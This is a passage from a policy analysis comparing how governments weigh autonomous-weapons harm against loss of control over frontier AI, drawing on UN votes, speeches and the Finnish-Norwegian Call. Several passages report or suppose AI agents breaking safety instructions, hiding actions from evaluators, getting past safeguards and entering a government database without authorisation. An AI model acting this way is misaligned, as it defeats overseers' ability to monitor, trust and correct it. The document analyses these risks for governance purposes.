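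| Systems covered | Weapons and connected components that can select and attack targets, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention | "Frontier AI models", without a definition |
| Duties proposed | Control and human judgment, legal reviews, risk reduction, accountability | Testing before release, independent evaluation, incident reports, common standards |
| Who must act | States and their armed forces | Companies, governments, regional organisations and UN members |
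| Who would check | Each state, for its own weapons | Independent evaluators, and possibly a new international institution |
| What people control | The use of force in an attack | The behaviour of a model |
| Legal force | None of its own | None |

### Two meanings of human control

The weapons report treats control as a way of obeying the law. A commander or operator has to exercise enough judgment over an attack for it to be lawful, and states disagree about how much judgment is enough. Türkiye stated for the record that the text doesn't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon can act autonomously within mission limits that a person authorised earlier. Russia wants each state to decide what forms control should take.

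*Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), a study by the German parliament's research service, lists stricter criteria for human control over lethal autonomous weapons. They include understanding the system, being able to predict and monitor it, having an effective way to intervene, and knowing who is responsible. The study treats weapons that have lost their data link as a special case, because nobody can intervene in them. The expert group's report no longer includes predictability.

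The Call says AI should remain under "human direction, oversight and control" but defines none of these terms. The UN scientific panel's definition of loss of control is more helpful, since it implies that people have control if they can reliably direct, constrain and stop an AI system. This standard doesn't depend on the laws of war or on whether the system ever harms anyone.

Suppose an army buys a frontier model to direct its attack drones. If the model hid a forbidden action from its evaluators before the sale, that is a failure of the kind the Call's signatories worry about. The weapons report barely addresses it, because states removed the references to design and development. If the model works perfectly and a commander uses it to attack a crowded market, the attack is plainly unlawful, but nobody has lost control of the model. If the model only lists targets and an officer approves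 each one after a few seconds, the case probably falls outside both texts, because the officer's approval counts as human intervention and the model has done what its users asked.

Control over an attack is a poor safeguard against faults that begin in training, because a commander can supervise a strike and still have no way of knowing that every copy of the model has the same hidden tendency. Control over a model doesn't address who gives the orders or whom they affect. A perfectly obedient model would meet that standard even if it obeyed a government that used it to kill civilians.

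### What the UN panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave some reasons in September to doubt that careful operators would be enough. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that people could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal its makers did not intend, is capable enough to pursue it, and works in surroundings that allow this. All three conditions were present in the OpenAI incident.

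The panel offers two readings of the incident. The default is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which better practice could fix. The reading that worries the panel more is that today's training may give agents their own goals, and that agents may deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Agents that understand their safeguards could find ways past them, so protections that work now might not work later. The panel concludes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

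*Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (Business Standard, 2026) recounts the best-known warning of AI catastrophe. In its preliminary report in July, the panel found no guarantee that increasingly capable AI would avoid causing catastrophic harm. This is a much weaker finding than a prediction of catastrophe, which the panel did not make. In September the panel added that uncertainty about severe loss of control is not evidence of safety.

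The panel also thinks the problem for governments is moving from AI models to AI agents, and it wants assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. The Call's signatories ask for tests of models before release, but a model could pass those tests and behave differently once a company has given it tools, memory and access to a network.

### Military exclusions in civilian AI law

The two best-known European laws on civilian AI largely exclude military uses. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The Act still governs a chatbot sold to the public if an army also subscribes to it, but it does not govern the army's use.

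The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, excludes matters of national defence (Article 3(4)). States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions (Article 3(2)).

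These exclusions matter for weapons talks because a state can't point to its civilian AI law as evidence that it already regulates military AI. Campaigners have tried to bring the subject to Geneva. The UN disarmament office's page for the expert group's meetings (UNODA, 2026) lists a side event on 1 September that compared the EU Act with South Korea's AI law. Its title included the phrases "Security Exceptions" and "Military AI Beyond Weapons".

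### What falls between the two texts

AI that recommends targets is the largest omission, because armed forces already use it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack through six stages, from data collection to the assessment after the strike. In the story, algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month as potential targets, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. Airwars says the technology is in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

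Decision-support software does most of the finding and sorting of targets, but the adopted description, like the earlier draft, doesn't cover it as long as a person decides to attack. Sari's broad reading would include it only where it feeds a weapon that can attack by itself. There was also a practical reason to leave it out, since SIPRI researchers warned that adding it could reopen the argument over definitions and force the group to start over.

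Each text partly covers general-purpose models in military service. Under the Call, a company would test its model before release. The tests might reveal that the model deceives evaluators, but probably not whether it can tell a barracks from a school in poor satellite images. The weapons report becomes relevant once an army connects the model to a weapon, but by then the developer has made most of the important choices. Companies also update models often. Horan and colleagues want armed forces to keep reviewing the legality of systems that have materially changed, which would help.

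Cyber operations by AI agents can fall outside both kinds of document. The Call's signatories cite unauthorised access to computer systems as a danger, but their examples are of AI evading its testers. If a military agency deliberately sends an agent to break into a power company's network, and it does so, nobody has lost control. If the agent steals data or causes a blackout without killing anyone, it is not a lethal weapon either. The operation is also outside the UN panel's mandate, which is non-military. Existing international law still applies to such an operation, but the new AI texts leave it out.

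### What the wording can reveal about motives

No published study seems to have systematically coded states' submissions on AI for the risks they emphasize. Such a study could compare the same governments' statements in a weapons forum and a frontier AI forum, with two people independently recording the harm, the victims and the remedy in each statement. The level of agreement between the two coders would show whether the categories were reliable.

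The documents would be a problem, however. UNODA lists five working papers for the expert group's 2026 sessions, and only two are from governments acting for themselves, Egypt and Türkiye. The others are from the chair, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association. Delegates spoke far more than they wrote, but In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal evening session, so the public record is thinnest on the most disputed subject. The UN's machine transcripts also contain mistakes. One changes "control and human judgment" to "controlling human judgment", an error that a keyword search would miss.

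Even a perfect record would not fully show governments' motives. When a text requires consensus, an omission may reflect one government's objection and the exhaustion of the others. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations, and In den Bosch said that it was no delegation's preferred text. The report's omission of ethics therefore does not mean that 128 governments consider ethics unimportant. A voluntary declaration like the Call is better evidence of what its signatories believe, but endorsing it requires very little of them.

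A document may also leave out a subject because the institution's mandate already excluded it. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute put national defence outside its work, so the defence exclusion in its AI convention is almost no evidence of how the drafters ranked battlefield harm against loss of control.

Türkiye is a useful case because it took part in both texts. In Geneva its delegation joined the consensus but opposed any step towards a binding instrument, and insisted that the report did not require anyone to share source code or training data. Seventeen days later its foreign minister's name was on the Call, which asks companies to give independent evaluators sufficient access to assess their models. These positions could mean that Türkiye considers frontier models more dangerous than autonomous weapons. They could equally mean that it wants to protect its drone manufacturers, while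 rules on frontier models would mostly burden companies in other countries.

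## How governments explain their priorities

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's summary listed control, accountability and equitable access as the main themes. Several governments put equitable access first, although it fits neither the battlefield-harm framing nor the loss-of-control framing.

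### The General Assembly and the Security Council, September 2026

António Guterres speaks for no government, but he raised both risks throughout the autumn. Before the debate he told reporters that runaway AI was an existential threat, alongside the climate crisis and inequality (Global Issues, *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). On 22 September he told the Assembly that "killer robots must have no place in our future" and asked countries to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", meaning roughly that development should not get ahead of safeguards. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) adds that he blamed a lack of accountability more than the technology itself.

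Guterres repeated the argument to the Security Council on 24 November, four days after the Geneva conference ended. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he again called for urgent talks on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, and also for common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify its risks. He called linking AI to nuclear command a recipe for catastrophe. These demands share a concern with accountability. He wants companies to answer for the systems they build, and he does not want armies to use AI as "a convenient alibi" for a killing.

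France held the Council presidency in September and called a meeting on AI for the day after his Assembly speech. It was the Council's first on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. But France justified the meeting largely by the risk of misuse, arguing that AI makes dangerous knowledge of cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Council already deals with weapons and terrorism, whereas a system that escapes its developer is harder to fit into the Council's mandate, at least until it affects another country. That had arguably begun to happen. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

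The invited speakers mostly wanted more regulation. Yoshua Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as the main threats. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he asked for licensing of frontier AI. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Altman argued that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify what models can do, and common tests for loss of control and misuse.

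Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been hit by the July attack, was the most sceptical of the framing. He warned against science-fiction imagery and said the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, whether between attackers and defenders or between a few countries and the rest. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) includes no limits on autonomous weapons in its summary of the executives' proposals. Amodei's company was then in court with the Pentagon over that subject.

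### The United States

American officials focused more on the danger of global control over AI than on battlefield harm or loss of control. Donald Trump spoke less than an hour after Guterres and said that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He conceded that every major technology brings challenges, but compared people who warn about AI to those who had predicted disaster from global warming, according to the Altoona Mirror's *World leaders diverge on AI at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said, as quoted in China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added that his government would watch the technology closely.

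Trump also announced that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" from now on (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). This will make those documents harder to interpret, because the term may now refer to any AI product, while elsewhere it usually signals concern about systems that become more capable than their makers. A researcher who counted its appearances would wrongly conclude that the US government had become preoccupied with losing control of AI.

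Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global institutions, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reports that he instead wants each country to build its own capacity to understand and use AI. Kratsios didn't claim that loss of control was impossible, and a government can take that risk seriously while refusing to let an international body manage it.

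Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, had made a similar argument in June, when he told a summit in Washington that governments should see AI as an opportunity and not primarily as something to restrict. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also urged partnerships among free-market economies. Over three months, three officials gave compatible reasons, citing economic growth, American leadership and national decision-making.

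None of these reasons is specifically about weapons. American delegates in Geneva had pressed for cuts to the expert group's text earlier that month. In his Assembly speech, Trump defended the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, according to The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts* records his boast early in the speech that "our military is the most powerful on earth". It is reasonable to infer that military advantage matters to the American position on autonomous weapons, but these officials did not give it as their reason for rejecting rules on frontier AI.

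### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Both concerns arose in a contract dispute in the United States, described in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

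Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about reliability. In a public statement in February 2026, he accepted that partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, were vital to the defence of democracies, and that fully autonomous weapons might become so. But he said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. This battlefield concern and the concern about loss of control both rest on doubt about whether a model will do what people intend. Surveillance is a different problem, because a government could use a reliable model to spy on its citizens.

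Courts have so far ruled once for each side. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, two days after Amodei addressed the Security Council, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

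The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. So the Pentagon was also worried about control over an AI system, but it feared interference by the developer, while Anthropic feared what the model or its users might do. The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian Call would presumably welcome stronger developer control, but the Pentagon sees it as giving a private company influence over a military system.

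In comparing governments, the dispute is useful mainly because it shows that the US government does not simply repeat what its AI industry tells it. A leading American developer asked for limits on both risks, seeking those on weapons in a contract and those on frontier AI at the Security Council. The government rejected both requests because officials did not want to be bound by a supplier's conditions or by international ones.

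### China

Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that some countries were forming exclusive technology blocs and forcing others to take sides. He said this would split technical standards, make systems incompatible and hold back smaller countries. He also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony".

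Fu did address both risks, more briefly. He asked states to be cautious and responsible with military AI, to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, and to make sure humans always have the final decision. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he also opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians, both of which humanitarian law already forbids. On civilian systems, he wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation for risks that arise within AI itself and from its effects.

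Fu proposed the opposite of the American remedy. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a larger voice for developing countries, and he promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) also describes China as not opposed to oversight within the UN. The stated reason is fairness to countries that are behind in AI. Rules made at the UN would also constrain American companies, which have the strongest models, and Fu's support for open-source AI matches what Chinese developers already sell. These facts suggest that the position also serves China's interests, but that is an inference, and it doesn't show that the stated reason is insincere.

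A working paper that China submitted to the expert group in July 2022 is more specific about autonomous weapons than Fu's speech. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, they act without human control throughout, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The inability to stop them and the unexpected learning come very close to the definition of loss of control, so China has in effect included that risk in its definition of a forbidden weapon. But few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban in those terms would require China to give up little.

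### Russia and India

Russia's deputy UN ambassador told the Security Council that reducing the risks of AI meant first of all ensuring human control over what it does. He said that states should decide on those controls nationally and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) quotes no particular danger that worried him. Russia takes almost the same position on autonomous weapons in Geneva, where it wants each state to choose its own form of human control. Its position appears to concern who makes the rules, whichever risk is being discussed.

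Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, has offered a different defence of the changes that Russia and the United States made to the Geneva text. He says the two countries were removing value judgments and bringing the text into line with humanitarian law. He told the news site Lenta.ru that Russians of course value human dignity, but asked how anyone would turn it into a specific treaty provision. Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) presents this as his own opinion, so it is not an official reason. His point is a fair drafting objection to a clause on ethics, but it doesn't explain why the two delegations also wanted to delete predictability and reliability, which engineers can test.

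India also resists a weapons treaty. Its delegates have called a binding instrument premature while states still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. They prefer to keep discussions in the CCW, which in their view balances humanitarian concerns against military need. On frontier AI, the Indian government mostly emphasises access. At the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, it presented AI above all as a means of development that poorer countries should share. India therefore gives both battlefield harm and loss of control less priority than people focused on those risks want.

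### European governments

Britain came closest to a pure loss-of-control position. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the heads of AI companies had told the Council that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster", and he agreed. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Britain also holds that the legality of autonomous weapons depends on the context, which leaves armed forces much more freedom.

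French officials used similar language but had more mixed aims. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the runaway computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and to the early atomic age. He said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. The day before, Emmanuel Macron had told the Assembly that a race to build frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and the means to audit them without relying on a few private companies. He also asked for more international cooperation on AI in defence, space and cybersecurity. Macron seems to worry mainly about dependence on other countries' technology, and to see the other dangers as results of it.

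*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, also pressed in the Assembly for stronger controls. Finland had launched its Call with Norway a day earlier. Finland does not support every arms control treaty, however. In January 2026 Finland, which has a long border with Russia, left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines because it wanted the option of using them for defence. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

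Other European governments have framed AI's security risks more broadly. On 31 December 2025, as its term on the Security Council ended, Slovenia issued a joint statement with France, Denmark and Greece. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, the statement recognised AI's potential for peace and security but acknowledged significant risks from irresponsible use. That wording covers both a drone strike and a laboratory failure. Austria, by contrast, puts autonomous weapons first and has long campaigned for a treaty on them.

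Volodymyr Zelenskyy's speech to the Assembly was harder to classify because he described a loss of human control over a war rather than over a frontier model. He warned that machines might soon be making decisions in combat alongside people, and ABC News quotes him as saying that "we need peace before we reach that point." Putting peace first is understandable for a country that has to build drones on a vast scale, and it doesn't commit Ukraine to a treaty that would restrict them.

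### Latin America, Africa and the Pacific

Latin American governments are among the longest-standing supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons. In the Belén Communiqué of February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent talks on a binding instrument. They cited humanitarian, legal, security and ethical dangers, and wanted to keep weapons under "meaningful human control". Members of the West African bloc ECOWAS made a similar call in Freetown in April 2024. New Zealand favours strict limits on where autonomous weapons operate and what they attack.

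Not all of these governments put battlefield harm first when they speak about AI in general. In his September speech, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked a handful of technology companies for promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. He said that failing to regulate big technology companies and AI would be an unforgivable omission. Lula's concern is the power of foreign companies, which is at least as good a reason for rules on frontier AI as for a weapons treaty.

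Liberia, then a member of the Security Council, also supported action on frontier AI. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned the Council not to let "the cost of today's hesitation" become tomorrow's catastrophe. Elsewhere in New York that week, six governments sponsored a forum with the UN human rights office, the ICRC and campaigners, where ministers and UN officials asked states to start negotiating a weapons treaty in November. Nothing in the speeches suggests that attention to loss of control had led these governments to drop weapons from their agendas.

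### Governments that fit neither camp

The table sets out what seven governments have said about rules on each risk.

| Government | Binding rules on autonomous weapons | International rules on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Resists them | Rejects global governance |
| Russia | Resists them | Wants each state to set its own controls |
| India | Calls them premature | Stresses access and development |
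| China | Would ban a narrowly defined class | Wants the UN to lead |
| United Kingdom | Says legality depends on context | Wants a single set of global standards |
| Türkiye | Opposes steps towards them | Signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call |
| Brazil | Supports a treaty | Wants regulation of AI and large technology companies |

Only Britain and Türkiye seem to belong to a loss-of-control camp, because they are more willing to accept rules on frontier AI than on weapons. None of the seven is more willing to accept rules on weapons than on frontier AI. The United States and Russia resist outside limits on both, and Brazil wants rules on both. China's statements are closer to Brazil's than to those of the United States, but it defines a forbidden weapon narrowly, so its support for rules on weapons is weaker than it looks in the table's first column. South Korea would not fit the table, because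 its president, Lee Jae Myung, emphasised to the Assembly the danger that AI would deepen inequality.

### Which explanations fit these positions

Military advantage explains governments' statements on weapons fairly well. The United States, Russia, India, Britain and Türkiye all have forces or arms industries that could gain from autonomy, and none of them wants a treaty now. Costa Rica, which hosted the Belén conference, has no army. Military advantage explains positions on frontier AI much less well. Britain and the United States are close military allies and both are cautious about a weapons treaty, but Miliband and Kratsios gave the Council nearly opposite advice on frontier AI.

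The influence of a domestic AI industry doesn't reliably predict how a government talks about risk. US officials hear from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly, so they should worry most about loss of control if governments learn that concern from frontier developers. But the American speaker set aside the stark warnings that the two companies' chief executives gave the Council. Industry interest better predicts resistance to limits. The United States has the most to lose from rules on frontier models, while France wants to catch up and qualifies its support. Finland and Norway can ask for strict testing knowing that the cost would fall mostly on other countries' companies.

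Exposure to war explains less about a government's position on AI weapons than one might expect. Ukraine's president spoke with urgency about AI on the battlefield, but Latin American states at peace have done much more to promote a treaty. India and Pakistan are in conflict with each other, and technology plays a growing part in that conflict, yet Pakistan wants strict limits on autonomous weapons while India resists a treaty. Their shared exposure can't explain this difference, but India's larger economy and arms budget might, since India could expect to win a race in such weapons.

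Two of the less prominent explanations have some support in the American case. Trump's comparison with climate warnings fits a government that generally discounts slow or uncertain dangers. The choice of speaker may also have mattered. The White House sent its science adviser to a meeting on international security, while Britain and France sent foreign ministers. An official responsible for technology policy will naturally talk about innovation. But Trump had taken the same position the day before, so a different speaker would probably have changed only the emphasis.

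The effect of campaigns is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute, whose president demanded a halt to the most dangerous AI development that week, also co-sponsored the New York forum on autonomous weapons. It was clearly in contact with supportive governments on both subjects. But governments that already wanted a treaty had good reason to invite campaigners, so the contact doesn't show who persuaded whom.

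### How much a speech commits a government to

All these positions come from speeches and statements, which are weak evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation. Speakers choose words for several audiences and rarely have to say what they would give up. Within two days, Guterres, Fu, Altman and the Russian delegate all endorsed human control over AI. But they could not have agreed on a treaty article, because Russia uses the phrase to mean controls that each state sets for itself, while Guterres wants independent oversight.

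Second-hand reporting adds further uncertainty, because much of the public account of the Council meeting comes from news agencies that chose which sentences to carry. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, gave China's ambassador his own article, while its report on the meeting summarised Kratsios in one sentence about not pressing the pause button. That summary omits his objection to global governance, which matters more for treaty talks.

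Refusals are probably more informative than endorsements. A government can endorse human control without giving anything up, but Kratsios refused something in front of allies, many of whom wanted it. Still, a refusal may be narrower than it seems. Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" in the same week that the United States and China made a narrow deal on AI incidents, so he evidently did not object to every international agreement on AI.

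## What votes and signatures show

Votes and signatures are easier to compare than speeches, because every government responds to the same text. The longest series of votes on AI in weapons comes from the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

### Four votes on autonomous weapons

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes in favour |
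|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 93% |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 92% |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | 92% |

The 2024 and 2025 figures come from two articles by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 figures come from 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN's meeting record.

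Votes in favour rose from 156 in 2025 to 163 in 2026, but eight more states voted and the share in favour hardly moved, so the rise does not mean that campaigners won over seven governments. The full Assembly votes on each text again after the committee does, and the two counts are easily confused. In December 2023 the Assembly's result was 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). A year later 166 states voted in favour there. The committee's count fell by three over the same year, so the Assembly's increase does not show that the text gained 14 new supporters. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* lists the five countries whose votes raised the 2024 total from 161 in the committee to 166 in the Assembly: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and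 Grenada.

Russia and Belarus have voted no in the committee every year. India, Mali and Niger joined them in 2023 but did not vote no in 2026. North Korea and Israel abstained in 2023 and voted no in 2026. The most important change was by the United States, which voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024, under Joe Biden, and against it in 2025 and 2026, under Donald Trump.

Neither India nor the United States had changed its mind about a treaty. India still calls one premature, and Biden's officials opposed one even while voting yes. The US military wanted autonomous weapons under both presidents, so military interest alone doesn't explain the American switch.

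The resolutions have also changed. In 2023 states asked only for a report from the Secretary-General. In 2024 they agreed to hold consultations in New York open to every UN member, and in 2025 they called on the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", as Stop Killer Robots summarises it. A state could reasonably have supported the 2023 request but not the 2025 one.

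Even the later resolutions called for much less than a treaty. *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) uses the campaign's data to list 12 governments that opposed a global ban in January 2026. Five of them (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) cast the only no votes in October. The other seven (Britain, Australia, Estonia, India, Japan, Poland and South Korea) did not vote no. Support is also lower when a resolution affects something powerful states value more. In 2025 the committee approved a general text on military AI by 166 votes to 5, but one on AI in nuclear command by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

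### How many states want a treaty

Midway through the Geneva conference of November 2026, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 nations "backed the move", while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

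The campaign's research team compiles its counts from what governments say at meetings. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) explains that an earlier total included any state that spoke for itself, joined a joint statement, or belonged to a group that made one. Brazil's joint statement in September had the support of 47 countries, and a single speaker for the African Group could add many more. If the campaign used the same method in November, the 98 probably include states whose delegates never spoke. By the last morning of the expert group's September session, only 53 states had spoken in their own name.

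The team has published two other totals. It had recorded 130 states that expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point since its monitoring began, and 76 that had agreed to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Some of the 76 had not explicitly asked for the result to be binding. At least 33 of the 163 governments that voted yes in October were therefore not on record as wanting a treaty, unless they had declared support in the weeks between the count and the vote.

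These totals are useful to campaigners because 70 of the 76 states belonged to the CCW, five more than the majority needed to require a negotiating conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any state can propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 agree, a conference must follow, open to states outside the CCW as well. But the 70 states had endorsed a text as a basis for talks, which did not commit them to using Article 8 over the objections of Russia and the United States.

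### The Finnish-Norwegian Call and the weapons treaty

If concern about loss of control draws governments' attention away from battlefield harm, those that signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models should be less willing than others to accept a weapons treaty. The Call remained open after its launch, so any comparison needs a fixed date. On 21 September 2026, the list published by the President of Finland had signatories from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

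The European Commission also signed, but this count excludes it because it is not a state. The count also excludes Kenya, which is not among the 128 parties listed in UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. Of those 128 parties, 19 signed and 109 did not.

The number of supporters ranges from 76 to 130 depending on the test, but Fleck names all the opponents. The table therefore sorts CCW members by whether they openly opposed a binding ban in January 2026. North Korea is one of the 12 opponents but is not a CCW member.

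| CCW members | Openly oppose a binding ban | Support it or are undecided | Total | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Call | 2 (Australia, Estonia) | 17 | 19 | 11% |
| Did not sign | 9 (Belarus, India, Israel, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States) | 100 | 109 | 8% |
| All | 11 | 117 | 128 | 9% |

There is essentially no relationship between signing and opposing a ban. With no relationship at all, one would expect 1.6 of the 11 opponents to have signed, and two did. Opponents make up a slightly larger share of signatories than of non-signatories, but if Estonia had not signed, they would make up 6% of signatories and 9% of the others.

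A table of committed supporters alone could look different, because the middle column also includes undecided governments. If all 98 states that back a binding instrument are CCW members, they make up 77% of the membership. Support would then be higher among signatories than among other members if at least 15 of the 19 signatories are among the 98, and lower otherwise. Australia, Estonia and Türkiye are unlikely to be among them, and Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding instrument in September. The highest realistic support among signatories is therefore 16 of 19 (84%), compared with 82 of 109 other members (75%). Some of the 98 may be outside the CCW, as six of the earlier 76 were, which would lower the threshold slightly.

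Diplomatic activity may distort the comparison. A foreign ministry with a large staff and an interest in multilateral work may both sign an AI declaration and endorse a weapons treaty, even if its leaders care little about either risk. A rough way to allow for this is to compare only governments already active on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research names 25 countries that made five or more contributions to the expert group's session in March 2026. Seven of them later signed the Call, and one of these, Australia, opposes a ban (14%), compared with seven of the 18 that did not sign (39%). In this group, signatories look more open to a weapons treaty, the reverse of what the crowding-out theory predicts. But with so few countries, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

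Alliances seem to explain opposition better than signing the Call does. Seven of the 11 opponents in the table are the United States and its treaty allies, and two more, Russia and Belarus, are allied with each other. Alliance alone clearly doesn't explain opposition, since Germany, Canada and Norway are also American allies and are not on the list. Estonia and Latvia are both in NATO, both border Russia and both signed the Call, but only Estonia is among the opponents. Neither concern about frontier AI, as far as a signature measures it, nor exposure to Russia can explain that difference.

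### The vote on small arms

On the day of the 2026 vote on autonomous weapons, the United States also cast the only vote against a resolution on the illicit trade in small arms. Japan, Colombia and South Africa had proposed it. They asked states to carry out a 2001 UN programme through measures such as national controls and weapons tracing, and to discuss newer problems such as 3D-printed guns. A government's view of AI has no bearing on these requests. The resolution had passed without a vote every year from 2022 to 2025.

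日本時事新聞 gives the results for six resolutions on conventional weapons that the United States opposed that day.

| Resolution, 29 October 2026 | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arms | 178 | 1 | 0 | United States |
| Improvised explosive devices | 176 | 1 | 2 | United States |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 151 | 1 | 25 | United States |
| Cluster munitions | 138 | 1 | 38 | United States |
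| Anti-personnel landmines | 158 | 2 | 20 | United States, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 163 | 5 | 9 | United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus, North Korea |

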